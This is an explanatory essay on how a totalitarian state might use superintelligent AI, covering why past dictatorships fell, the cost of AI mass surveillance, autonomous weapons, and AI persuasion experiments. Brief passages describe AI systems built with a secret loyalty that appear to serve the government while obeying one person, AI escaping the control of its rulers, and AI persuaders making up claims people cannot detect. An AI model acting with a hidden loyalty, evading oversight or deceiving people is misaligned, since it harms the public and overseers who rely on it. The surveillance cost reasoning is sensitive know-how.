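# How a totalitarian state could use godlike AI, and what this means for international coordination

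## What is feared when people speak of a totalitarian state with godlike AI?

A totalitarian state with godlike AI is a hypothetical government whose rulers hold nearly complete power over a population and use AI far more capable than any person to keep it. Philosophers, political scientists and AI researchers discuss it as one of the worst possible outcomes of AI development. Every ruler so far has needed many people to obey him, above all his enforcers, the soldiers, police, informers and officials who carry out his orders. The fear is that sufficiently capable AI might end that need.

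In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues that today's autocracies can only be so repressive because they need people to carry out the repression, and people often balk at some degree of cruelty, while machines would not. *Autonomous Weapons and Incentives for Oppression*, published on the political science blog Duck of Minerva in 2016, makes an economic version of the argument. A leader who relies on a police force or militia has to pay for its loyalty, so he has a strong incentive to acquire technology that does the work without those payments.

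Rulers have also needed people to staff factories, pay taxes and fight wars, which gives those people bargaining power. Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, reviewed the research on why democracies arose and concluded that elites tended to share power when they depended on mass armies, tax revenue and educated workers. Most European countries brought in universal suffrage around the time of major wars. He found less support for the rival theory that elites shared power because they feared an armed public, since there is little correlation between gun ownership and democracy. He also warns that democracy is young and the samples are small, so this is only a plausible reading of history. If it is right, a dictator who replaced his police and informers with robots would still leave his subjects some bargaining power as long as he needed human farmers and engineers.

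### What the words mean

A totalitarian state tries to control nearly all of public and private life, tolerates no independent organisation and uses terror to enforce this. An authoritarian state monopolises political power but leaves more of life alone, so people can often run a business or practise a religion if they stay out of politics. The career-advice charity 80,000 Hours argues in *Risks of stable totalitarianism* that totalitarian states differ in demanding complete subservience from the whole population, and that they use mass violence, intrusive policing and an official ideology because hardly anyone submits willingly. It cites figures from the democracy research institute V-Dem, which classes about half of the world's countries as autocratic. In a fifth of all countries, citizens have no vote for their leaders or legislators at all. Very few of these are totalitarian in the strict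 sense.

"Godlike AI" is the popular name for what researchers usually call superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. The technology investor Ian Hogarth popularized the name in an April 2023 *Financial Times* essay, *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*. He thought that the term AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do any task a human can) did not convey the enormity of such a system. He described a computer that learns and develops by itself, understands its surroundings without supervision and can transform the world around it. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where the essay was reposted, complained that the phrase was sensationalist and gave critics an easy target.

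Amodei prefers "powerful AI", or "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He means AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do anything a person can do through a computer, works unsupervised for as long as necessary and runs in many copies at once. He asks readers to imagine 50 million such geniuses appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027 and thinking ten times as fast as we do. This is a lower bar than godlike AI, though perhaps not much lower in practice. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that these geniuses would immediately start improving AI further, so a world with nothing more advanced than them would not last long enough to be worth analysing.

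No existing system is godlike, or even amounts to Amodei's country of geniuses. In another 2026 essay, Amodei writes that powerful AI is still to come, and that it is likely if the scaling laws hold for another year or two. These laws describe the regular improvement developers get from training AI on more data with more compute (specialised chips and the processing they provide). In his January essay, he allowed that powerful AI might also be considerably further away. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he expects AI to surpass humans "at essentially everything" within a few years if progress continues at its present rate, which he grants is not certain. Amodei sells the product whose power he is forecasting, which is a reason to treat his forecasts with some caution. Zvi, who is if anything more worried about AI than Amodei, put the chance of powerful AI by the end of 2027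 at under 10%.

### Three separate claims

People who warn of AI tyranny often treat three claims as one: that AI could tighten a regime's control at home, make that control permanent, and extend it abroad. These claims need to be considered separately because evidence for one may not support another.

One fear is that a government could use AI to control its own population by watching everyone and replacing its human enforcers. Such a government might still fall. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany and the Khmer Rouge, and no amount of domestic surveillance would have stopped them. A ruler's death could also set off a quarrel over who commands the AI. Of the feared outcomes, domestic control requires the least advanced technology. The 2016 argument on Duck of Minerva assumed only autonomous weapons linked to systems that track people's movements, faces and online activity, none of which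 requires superintelligence.

People also fear that such a regime could be permanent. 80,000 Hours uses "stable totalitarianism" for a totalitarian regime that lasts for many millennia or forever because the usual causes of collapse no longer operate. Lock-in is a broader term for a condition in which nobody, including later generations, can change a regime's rules or values any longer. Lock-in does not require terror. Von Knebel suggests that the most durable autocracies of an automated future might resemble the Gulf states, where the government provides for its citizens and enjoys some real popularity. A regime could also achieve lock-in without conquest by entrenching itself in one large country, and 80,000 Hours thinks this may be the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long-term future.

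A state can gain power over other countries without being tyrannical at home. It needs a decisive strategic advantage, a technological or military lead large enough to dominate all rivals. A state with such a lead might not have to fight, since a credible threat could be enough to make other governments give it what it wants. Britain at its height ruled about a quarter of the world's land and people while it had an elected parliament. When Amodei writes that countries might "worse yet" use AI to gain power over other countries, Zvi finds the phrase bizarre because states have used nearly every technology that way, and he thinks the United States is the country most likely to try it with AI. Conversely, a government can be monstrous to its own people without seeking power over other countries.

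80,000 Hours says that for tyranny to ruin humanity's whole future, a totalitarian regime would have to emerge, dominate all or much of the world, and entrench itself indefinitely. Each added condition makes that outcome less likely, although meeting one can help a regime meet another. Pressure from other states is one of the main things that have ended totalitarian regimes, so a regime that dominated the world would find it easier to last. Doubting that a regime could last indefinitely is no reason to worry less that one could emerge or dominate the world.

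The possibility of control abroad also makes this a problem between governments. A state that fears a rival's AI can try to build its own first, or agree with the rival that both will hold back. Such an agreement is worth little unless each side can verify that the other is keeping it.

### An AI that obeys

In the totalitarian scenario, the AI obeys its rulers, and the danger comes from how those rulers would use it. Much of the writing on AI danger instead concerns loss of control, in which AI systems act against the wishes of everyone who is supposed to direct them, including rulers. This was Hogarth's main fear in the essay that brought the phrase "godlike AI" into popular use. He wrote of a force "beyond our control or understanding" that might make the human race obsolete or destroy it, and he doubted that the Chinese Communist Party would let a company build an AGI that could become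 more powerful than Xi Jinping.

Amodei treats these dangers separately. Under "autonomy risks" he asks what goals his country of geniuses would have. Under "misuse for seizing power" he assumes that it follows instructions and asks what happens if a dictator or rogue company gives them. The distinction matters because making AI reliably follow its operator's instructions does a great deal to prevent loss of control but nothing to stop a tyrant who is the operator, and may even give him a better tool.

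Even so, the two dangers have a common root. Zvi argues that if an AI could take over, anyone who controls that AI could too. *Extreme power concentration*, a second article from 80,000 Hours, makes a similar point. Power concentration means that a small group or a single state gains so much power that nobody else can check it, and this no longer requires many willing helpers. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million. Whoever runs an undertaking of that size has to persuade its staff that the work is at least acceptable, which would be unnecessary with a workforce of AI systems.

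The article also describes a case that falls between obedience and loss of control. Someone might build AI systems with a secret loyalty, so that they appear to serve the government or the army while actually working for one person. To the government this would look like loss of control, although the AI would be obeying that person perfectly.

### Why some rank it with extinction

The philosopher Toby Ord placed this fear within the theory of existential risk. *The Precipice* (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This includes extinction, the collapse of civilisation without hope of recovery, and what Ord calls unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives in a terrible form that it can never leave. He distinguishes dystopias that nobody wants but people cannot coordinate to escape, dystopias that most people mistakenly want,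 and dystopias that a small group enforces on everyone else. Permanent totalitarian rule is the standard example of the enforced kind.

The argument depends on the outcome being unrecoverable. The totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century killed tens of millions of people, and 80,000 Hours estimates the toll at perhaps more than 100 million. The Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of Cambodia's population in four years. Yet those regimes ended or changed, and the survivors and their children could build something else. If a regime never ends, the suffering has no limit in time and all the better futures are lost, which is also what makes extinction so bad on Ord's account. In 2008 the economist Bryan Caplan suggested that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction, since people would still be alive and living under it.

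How far one accepts this ranking depends on some assumptions that have little to do with AI. A reader who gives small weight to people not yet born will care more about the first decades of such a regime than about its thousandth year, and will see less reason to distinguish it from past tyrannies. The ranking also assumes that life under a locked-in regime would stay terrible. A dull and unfree but comfortable society would be a great loss on Ord's view, since humanity would have forfeited most of what it could have become, but hardly anyone would call it worse than extinction. 80,000 Hours describes stable totalitarianism as being as bad as extinction or worse, but places it below its most urgent problems because it thinks the chance is lower. The charity does include extreme power concentration, a broader category that requires neither terror nor a regime that lasts forever, in its top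 group.

### From Orwell to the AI companies

George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949) already describes most of what people fear. The Party watches its members through telescreens and intends to rule forever. A forbidden book in the novel lists four ways a ruling group can lose power: conquest from outside, a revolt of the masses, the rise of a discontented middle group, or the loss of its own will to govern. Three totalitarian states divide the world, and none can defeat the others, so the tyranny is permanent without being global. It also takes a great deal of labour, because people have to monitor the telescreens and falsify old newspapers, which is the hero's job.

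In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed a repressive global regime among the existential risks. In "The Totalitarian Threat", a 2008 chapter in a book on global catastrophes that Bostrom co-edited, Caplan asked what had brought totalitarian regimes down and whether new technology or a world government might remove those causes. AI became central to the discussion with Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), in which he examined how the first project to build a superintelligent AI might gain a decisive strategic advantage.

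By 2026, people who build AI were also giving this warning. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports Amodei's worry that a handful of people could command an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation, in a democracy as well as a dictatorship. His list of those who might misuse AI this way starts with the Chinese Communist Party, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, other autocracies, and AI companies. Zvi calls the companies' fourth place "curious".

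## What has brought totalitarian regimes to an end?

Most of the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century collapsed or became much milder within a few decades. In excerpts from "The Totalitarian Threat" that he posted on Econlib (2005), Bryan Caplan asks whether their short lives were "inherent or accidental". If totalitarian rule tends to undermine itself, a permanent version is hardly worth worrying about, but if these regimes were just unlucky, a later dictator could study their mistakes and avoid them.

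### Caplan's explanation

According to an argument summarised by 80,000 Hours, totalitarian regimes ended because foreign powers defeated them or because new leaders turned out to be less totalitarian than the old ones. War ended Mussolini's Italy, Imperial Japan and Nazi Germany, which lasted less than thirteen years. The Soviet Union and China became less totalitarian under new leaders. The Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died in 1953. After Mao's death in 1976, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese go back to relatively normal lives and began moving the country towards a market economy. Both Communist Parties stayed in power, the Soviet party until 1991 and the Chinese party to this day, so the deaths of Stalin and Mao ended only the most extreme form of each regime.

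In his chapter *The totalitarian threat*, Caplan argues that these governments needed only a small fraction of their brutality to stay in power. They used the rest to try to turn ordinary, self-interested people into willing servants. A successor who did not share that ambition could stop most of the killing and still stay in power. In a later commentary on the forbidden book from *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary Part 6*, Caplan adds that revolutions select for "bloodthirsty risk-taking true believers", and that a country's prospects are bleak until that whole generation has died. The next leaders have usually made their careers in an established bureaucracy, which presumably rewards other qualities.

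If a totalitarian state trades with freer countries and learns from their technology, its future leaders will see how people live there, and Caplan expects this to demoralise them. The state could seal itself off, but then it would fall dangerously behind its rivals. Caplan calls this the totalitarian dilemma. A regime could escape it if technology solved the problem of succession or if there were no freer countries left, which is why he also worries about world government. His best example of a demoralised leader is probably Mikhail Gorbachev, who rose through the Communist Party, took over in 1985 and loosened its control. Within seven years, the Soviet Union had collapsed. Scholars still disagree about how much ideas from abroad contributed to the collapse.

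North Korea is hard to explain on Caplan's account. The Kim family has ruled it since 1948 and is now in its third generation. *Pyongyang's Survival Strategy* describes how outsiders expected the regime to fall when Russian aid stopped in the early 1990s, again when the less charismatic Kim Jong-il succeeded his father in 1994, and again after a famine in 1996–97 that killed more than a million people. In 1997, a team of American government and outside experts predicted that it would collapse within five years. North Korea also borders South Korea, which is far richer and freer and whose people speak the same language. The regime has kept its population isolated and accepted the resulting poverty.

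Hereditary rule may have helped the Kim regime in North Korea survive. One suggestion in the Econlib discussion was that a founder can trust his son enough to train him in brutality. A reader named Alcorn replied that the sons of exceptionally ruthless men will probably be less ruthless than their fathers, and that choosing from one family leaves few candidates. The Kims have managed two successions without softening much, but two cases are too few to settle the question.

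### How dictators lose power

There have been too few totalitarian regimes for useful statistics, and the available figures cover dictatorships in general. Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), counted 316 authoritarian leaders who lost power between 1946 and 2008 other than by natural death or a constitutional procedure such as an election or hereditary succession. Of the 303 whose fate he could establish, regime insiders removed 205, or 68%. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed 16. Svolik calls any removal by insiders a coup, even if the army played no part, so the 205 include Nikita Khrushchev, whose colleagues replaced him in 1964.

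On these figures, a dictator should mostly fear the people around him, but this is less true of rulers like Stalin. Svolik explains that a dictator's allies can restrain him only by threatening to overthrow him, since no court can enforce a bargain between them. A coup might fail, with terrible consequences for the plotters, so his allies may let him take a little more power than they agreed to. If he does this several times, he may become too strong for them to challenge. Svolik thinks few dictators get this far, but Stalin did through his purges and Mao did after 1958. Such rulers tend to leave office for reasons unconnected with their inner circle, as Stalin did when he died of a stroke.

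Later research found the same pattern among long-serving rulers. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022), in *After Putin*, studied 181 leaders of 123 dictatorships between 1992 and 2019, excluding monarchies. Among leaders who had ruled for at least twenty years, death in office accounted for 31% of exits, revolts for 24% and coups for only 10%. Svolik left out natural deaths, so his percentages are not directly comparable with these, but leaving out deaths here would not change the ratio of more than two revolts to every coup. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz also report, in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*, that since the Cold War coups have become a less common way for dictators to fall and popular protest a more common one.

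A dictator's death in office usually does not end the regime. Frantz and Kendall-Taylor studied all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. In 87% of cases, the regime was still intact through the following year, according to *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016). The political science site Good Authority reports that coups occurred in 6% of the years in which a leader died in office, compared with 32% when autocrats left in other ways. The difference persisted over five years. There are exceptions. In Guinea, for example, the army seized power after Sékou Touré died in 1984 with his succession unsettled. Kendall-Taylor nevertheless concludes in *When Dictators Die* that the advanced age of many dictators gives little reason to hope for change.

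These figures count against the idea that a dictatorship usually falls apart when its leader dies. They do not measure Caplan's claim, which is that heirs become milder, sometimes over decades. Gorbachev, for example, came to power 32 years after Stalin's death. The deaths of Stalin and Mao, Caplan's main examples, count as survival in these figures because the same party stayed in charge.

### How long regimes last

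A regime can outlive many leaders, so political scientists count regimes separately from leaders. Geddes, Wright and Frantz, in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (2014), identified 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. They treat a regime as over when the rules about who can belong to the leadership change. Iran therefore had one regime under the shahs and has had another under the clerics. The median regime lasted 14 years. Military governments had about a 13% chance of ending in any given year, compared with about 2% for monarchies. Regimes run by a dominant party, as in most communist states, also lasted much longer than military regimes or those built around one man, whose median was eight years.

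The communist states are the closest thing to a sample of totalitarian or formerly totalitarian regimes. Geddes and her colleagues followed the 16 that existed in 1988. Five of these countries, including the Soviet Union and East Germany, soon ceased to exist. Five others became democracies, and Afghanistan descended into warlordism. The old regime survived in the remaining five (China, Vietnam, Laos, Cuba and North Korea). Across the whole dataset of autocracies, more than half of the regimes that broke down gave way to a new autocracy.

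Even the most durable of these regimes were far from permanent. If a regime has the same probability *p* of ending every year, its chance of surviving *t* years is (1 − *p*)^*t*. With the monarchies' 2% annual risk, a regime has an even chance of lasting about 34 years and a 13% chance of lasting a century. To have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, it would need an annual risk of about 0.07%, nearly thirty times lower. Real risks rise and fall, so this is only a rough guide, but an everlasting dictatorship would be very different from those in the historical record.

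### Mass resistance

*The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth, 2020) examines 628 mass campaigns between 1900 and 2019 that tried to overthrow a government or win territorial independence. Among the 565 that had ended, 51% of the nonviolent campaigns and 26% of the violent ones succeeded, meaning that they achieved their aim within a year of their peak. The success rate for nonviolent campaigns was above 40% from the 1960s until about 2010 and reached 65% in the 1990s. Since 2010 it has been below 34%, even though people started more nonviolent campaigns in the 2010s than in any earlier decade.

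Governments may have become better at repression. For example, they infiltrate movements and provoke them into violence before the movements have broad support. Chenoweth finds changes in the movements themselves a more convincing explanation. The average campaign in the 1990s involved 2.7% of the population, while average peak participation since 2010 has been 1.3%. Movements have also relied too heavily on demonstrations and neglected general strikes and other forms of mass disobedience. These explanations are hard to separate, though, because a government that is good at infiltration will also keep movements small.

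These success rates may also be a poor guide to totalitarian states because they cover only campaigns that got started, and a state that tolerates no independent organisation tries to stop people from starting one. Chenoweth rejects the idea that nonviolent movements win only against weak governments. East Germany and communist Poland had both seemed stable, and observers tend to call a regime weak only after it has fallen.

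### Why rulers need obedience

Geddes and colleagues summarise a theory of government by the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues, which focuses on how rulers depend on their supporters. The *selectorate* is everyone with a formal role in choosing the leader. The *winning coalition* is the members of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in power. Both groups are large in a democracy, while a one-party state has a large selectorate and a small winning coalition.

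Suppose a ruler has a sum *R* to share among a winning coalition of *W* people. Each can receive up to *R*/*W*, so he can make a small coalition rich. He can also pay its members much less than that and still keep their loyalty. If a member defects to a challenger who will choose a new coalition from a selectorate of *S* people, the defector has about a *W*/*S* chance of being chosen. With a coalition of 1,000 and a selectorate of a million, that chance is one in a thousand, so most members would rather keep what they have.

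This helps to explain how a ruler who looks after the right people can survive while his country starves. Geddes and her colleagues agree that this group is central to understanding dictatorships, but think its size matters less than whose interests its members represent and whether they can restrain the ruler. They also point out that the theory cannot explain why regimes change, because it treats the type of regime as fixed. The theory also explains little about ordinary soldiers. Conscripts have no say in who rules and get few favours, but a ruler can fall if enough of them stop obeying.

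In Romania, for example, riots broke out in the town of Timişoara in December 1989, after years of severe shortages. Nicolae Ceauşescu, the dictator, called a rally in Bucharest to condemn the riots, but the crowd of about 100,000 turned on him. He promised higher salaries, and when that failed he ordered the security forces to disperse the crowd. As Svolik recounts, the protests then spread across the country and the army refused to keep using force. Within three days, Ceauşescu was under arrest, and he and his wife were executed after a summary trial.

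In Leipzig that October, about 70,000 people marched even though the East German government had assembled armed police and soldiers to stop them. Nobody fired, but this was not quite a mutiny, because no clear order to shoot came from Berlin and local officials decided against using force on such a large crowd. The Stasi, the East German secret police, had informers throughout society and knew the march was coming. The government had the information and weapons to stop it, but its officials were unwilling to start a massacre.

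Enforcers sometimes obey orders to use force against protesters. Chinese troops fired on protesters in Beijing in June 1989, and the Communist Party kept power. In 2011, Bashar al-Assad used military force against a nonviolent movement in Syria, and the government of Bahrain crushed another. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that when long-serving leaders died in office, their elites had generally agreed on the use of repression. Chenoweth thinks large movements that draw on many parts of society do best because they give enforcers and elites more reason to defect. For example, Serbian security forces disobeyed orders to shoot at demonstrators in 2000, and many white business owners in South Africa came to support the movement against apartheid after strikes, boycotts and sanctions.

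Each common cause of collapse involves people the ruler needed. In some of the examples below, the regime survived, but its leader lost power or it became less harsh. Economic failure has usually ended a regime only in combination with one of the other causes.

| Cause | Example | Human dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Defeat in war | Nazi Germany, 1945 | Soldiers to fight and workers to supply them |
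| Elite coup | Removal of Khrushchev, 1964 | Colleagues and commanders who help to run the state and can combine against its leader |
| Popular revolt | Romania, 1989 | Troops willing to keep using force against crowds |
| Failed succession | Softening of China after Mao | An heir willing to rule as his predecessor did |
| Economic failure | Shortages in Romania before 1989 | Workers to produce the wealth that pays supporters and enforcers |

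## How could a state use advanced AI to control its own people?

A ruler who wanted to stop depending on people would need substitutes for his informers, soldiers, propagandists and advisers. Amodei thinks AI could provide all of them, and he worries most about its use for surveillance, fully autonomous weapons, propaganda and strategic decision-making. Some of these uses are much closer than others. Commercial software can already read text cheaply enough to cover a whole country, but no government has an army that works without soldiers.

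### Surveillance

A secret police force has to collect information and interpret it. Phones, cameras and computers have taken over much of the collecting, but interpreting the information has still required people, and no regime has had enough of them to study everyone.

East Germany probably came closest to watching everyone, but even the Stasi had to choose whose apartments to bug. The BStU, the archive that holds the Stasi's files, gives the force about 91,000 full-time employees and 189,000 unofficial collaborators by 1988. Deutsche Welle's *Citizen Spies* (2008) attributes the figure of 189,000 to the historian Helmut Müller-Enbergs and reports an earlier estimate of 174,000. Some researchers suspect that the higher figure counts informers twice if they used more than one cover name. Either way, the Stasi had roughly one employee or informer for every 60 of the country's 16 million people.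 At that ratio, China would need a force of more than 20 million, about 8 million of them full-time.

Machine reading is far cheaper than human reading. If everyone speaks 16,000 words a day, a commonly cited average, each person says 5.8 million words a year. That is about 7.8 million tokens, the word fragments AI companies use to measure text. In October 2026, Google charged $0.10 per million tokens of text input for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of its cheapest models. At that price, reading everything one person says in a year would cost $0.78, and doing the same for 1.4 billion people would cost about $1.1 billion. Writing a short verdict on each person every day would add less than a cent per person to the annual cost.

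This figure leaves out recording and transcription, which could easily cost more than the reading. The same model accepts audio at $0.30 per million tokens. If a second of speech comes to 25 tokens, the rate Google gives for its speech models, and people talk at 150 words a minute, feeding in the recordings directly would cost around $25 billion a year. The state would also need a working microphone near every conversation. Using a small Chinese model, which DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* listed at $0.22 per million tokens outside peak hours in September 2026, would roughly double the cost of reading text. A large state could afford any of these prices, but it would need a great deal of compute, because 1.4 billion people would generate about 350 million tokens of text every second.

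*The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), makes a similar estimate for video. It assumes 100 million security cameras in the United States, one frame from each every ten seconds, 1,000 tokens per frame and the same price of $0.10 per million tokens. The total is about $30 billion a year, which Patel expects to fall tenfold each year because the price of a given level of AI ability has been falling at about that rate. The prices of the cheapest models on sale have not fallen in the same way. Google listed Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite at $0.075 per million tokens and the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at $0.30. This does not refute Patel, because the newer model is more capable, but a government that wanted better analysis each year might keep paying about the same.

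Much of the equipment for mass surveillance is already in place, as employees of OpenAI and Google argued in a court brief quoted in *I want the deal that the US government got*. They filed the brief in support of Anthropic, and put the number of surveillance cameras in the United States at about 70 million in 2018. Patel argues that manpower has been the real limit on mass surveillance there, since Americans have no constitutional protection for data they hand to banks, phone companies and internet providers. The claim about constitutional protection is a little too strong, because in 2018 the Supreme Court required police to get a warrant for long-term phone location records. Amodei says that the government could probably record every conversation in public places without violating the constitution, and that AI would make it possible to transcribe them all and work out who is loyal.

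He goes further and suggests that a powerful AI could list everyone who disagrees with the government, even people whose disagreement "isn't explicit in anything they say or do". No existing system comes close to doing this reliably, and accuracy is a much bigger obstacle than price.

Suppose that one person in 10,000 is organising against the regime, and that a system is 99% accurate in both directions. It flags 99% of organisers and clears 99% of everyone else. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a flagged person is an organiser is

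(0.99 × 0.0001) / (0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.0098,

or about one in 100. In a country of 1.4 billion, the system would correctly flag about 139,000 organisers and wrongly flag 14 million other people. A second check of the same accuracy would bring the share of organisers among those flagged twice to about half, but only if its mistakes were independent of those of the first. Two AI systems that read the same conversations would probably misread many of the same jokes.

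A government bound by law could do little with such a list. It would need evidence against each suspect, its courts would have to hear the cases, and millions of innocent people could sue or vote against it. A regime that rules by fear doesn't have these constraints, so it could deny a flagged person a passport or a promotion without explanation, or send an officer to question them. If questioning each of the 14 million people took an officer one working day, about 57,000 officers could question everyone on the list in a year. That is fewer people than the Stasi employed full-time, for a population almost 90 times as large as East Germany's.

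False alarms also do little to weaken deterrence. In this example, an organiser has a 99% chance of being flagged and everyone else has a 1% chance, so keeping quiet is still much safer. A judge would care that few of the people flagged are organisers, but this hardly affects someone deciding whether to join a protest. Errors would still harm the regime, because one in a hundred loyal army officers and engineers would also be flagged, and if the penalties were severe, the regime would make new enemies.

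Perhaps the best objection is that 99% accuracy is optimistic, and that the regime might never find out how accurate its system was. People who know the state is listening will watch what they say. To train or check the system, the police would need a reliable list of dissidents, and confessions are a poor source because frightened innocent people confess too. The regime might end up with a machine that detects carelessness or sarcasm rather than disloyalty. Even that could be enough to stop people from talking to each other about politics, which would make it hard for them to organise.

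### Autonomous weapons and police

A state could use autonomous weapons to replace soldiers and riot police who might refuse to shoot. Better surveillance would not have solved this problem for the East German government in Leipzig, where nobody was willing to start a massacre.

Amodei imagines millions or billions of armed drones, each with a powerful AI on board and all coordinated by a still more powerful AI. He thinks such a swarm could defeat any army and suppress dissent at home by following every citizen. He cites the war in Ukraine as a sign that warfare is moving in this direction, though he acknowledges that the drones there are not yet fully autonomous.

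Much of what this would require does not exist. The drones would need to navigate, tell people apart and withstand jamming without a human pilot, and someone would have to build them in enormous numbers. A regime can already track people through their phones, so it would need only enough drones to respond when surveillance found trouble. Using drones to follow everyone would take far more. Small battery-powered drones typically fly for about half an hour. If one then takes an hour to recharge, following a single person around the clock takes three drones, and following everyone in China takes more than four billion.

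Most police work is also harder to automate than killing. Officers search homes, arrest people who resist, guard prisoners and question witnesses. A drone can threaten a crowd, but it cannot pull someone out and take them to a cell. That would require robots that can physically handle people in stairwells and crowded rooms, which are much further from being developed than armed drones.

A ruler might not need to replace all of his police, though. He could leave ordinary work to human officers and use machines for the orders that people refuse. Even a modest force of machines could do much to prevent a mutiny, because a soldier who is thinking about changing sides has to guess whether other units will join him. If they don't, he is likely to be shot. If he knows that the machines around the palace will keep firing whatever happens, he has less reason to take the risk. If this is right, the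 danger could begin well before machines had replaced all of an army's soldiers.

The best objection is that a ruler with autonomous weapons still depends on people. He no longer needs pilots or riot police, but he needs mechanics, programmers, factory workers and chip suppliers. These people can strike, sabotage the machines or help a rival. However, they are fewer than the soldiers they replace, and they work far from the crowd. An engineer who updates the weapons' software may never have to decide whether to shoot anybody. To remove this dependence too, the ruler would have to automate the factories and the maintenance, which would mean automating much of the economy.

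Weapons are also of limited use against a general strike, because there is no crowd to disperse when workers stay at home. A government can force people to dig a canal at gunpoint, but it is much harder to force them to design good software.

Citizens might also build defences, such as jammers or counter-drones. Amodei replies that they would need comparably powerful AI to keep up with the government's, and that people in a dictatorship would not have it. This seems right if the government controls nearly all the compute. It is less convincing if capable AI runs on ordinary computers, although rebels would still lack drones to match the government's. All of this assumes that the machines would obey the ruler, which is a separate problem.

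### Personalised propaganda

Totalitarian states have employed vast numbers of teachers, journalists and party agitators to tell people what to think. AI could take over their work and also hold a separate conversation with every citizen, which they never could. Amodei worries about an AI companion that gets to know its user over years and uses what it learns to shape all of the user's opinions. He suggests that much more powerful versions of today's models could brainwash "many (most?) people" into tolerating a level of repression they would otherwise rebel against.

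The experimental evidence is better for persuasion than for any of the other instruments. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with either an AI or a human persuader, and rated the proposal again. The researchers did not tell participants which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes.

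The best human persuaders in most groups could win up to £1,000. The debaters included four world champions, who helped choose the topics and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The AI systems still did better than every human group, shifting opinion by about 13 points compared with the control group.

| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
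| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to the various groups of humans. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. An AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with the control group, while canvassers from a firm that had worked for the charity raised it by about 7 pence.

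The AI systems' advantage seems to come from volume. They wrote nearly 300 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held an AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, whether or not the claims were true. Participants were also largely unable to tell when a partner was making things up, which suggests that a state could use such systems to spread false propaganda.

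Most of the effect faded, however. In the conversations the researchers could follow up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

Other experiments give mixed evidence on how deep such changes go. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) found that discussing a conspiracy theory with a chatbot reduced believers' belief in it by about 20% on average, and the effect was just as large two months later. Political loyalty may be harder to change. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that, before the 2024 election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four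 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Similar conversations in Canada and Poland moved opposition voters by about ten points.

These experiments are very different from indoctrination. The participants volunteered, were paid, and went back to a society where they could hear the other side. Most discussed issues such as a tax or a planning rule. Indoctrination would have to change what people value and whom they trust, against their will and for years, and keep working when obedience requires sacrifice. No experiment has tested that, and no ethics board would approve one.

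It is also hard to tell whether the experiments understate or overstate AI's power to persuade. A dictatorship could repeat the conversation every day and silence anyone who argued back, so one 14-minute chat may greatly understate what it could do. Hackenburg and colleagues say that researchers still need to find out whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or add to it. On the other hand, the East German government controlled schools, newspapers and youth groups for forty years, and crowds still marched against it. Many of its citizens watched West German television in the evening, and all of them could see what was missing from the shops. Probably the best objection to Amodei's brainwashing scenario is that people learn about a regime from living under it, and even a very articulate chatbot may not be able to override experiences such as hunger.

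Propaganda can be very useful to a ruler even if it convinces nobody. If every online discussion is full of machine-written enthusiasm for the government, dissenters cannot tell how many others agree with them. Each may think he is alone and decide not to protest. AI can already write such comments, and it wouldn't need to become more persuasive for this to work.

### Advice and administration

A dictator cannot dismiss all his generals and ministers, because they know how to run the state. Amodei's fourth instrument is a "virtual Bismarck", an AI adviser on diplomacy, military planning, research and economic policy. It could also work out how best to combine surveillance, weapons and propaganda. Copies of the same AI could do the work of lower-ranking officials, such as assessing taxes, censoring books and deciding who gets an apartment.

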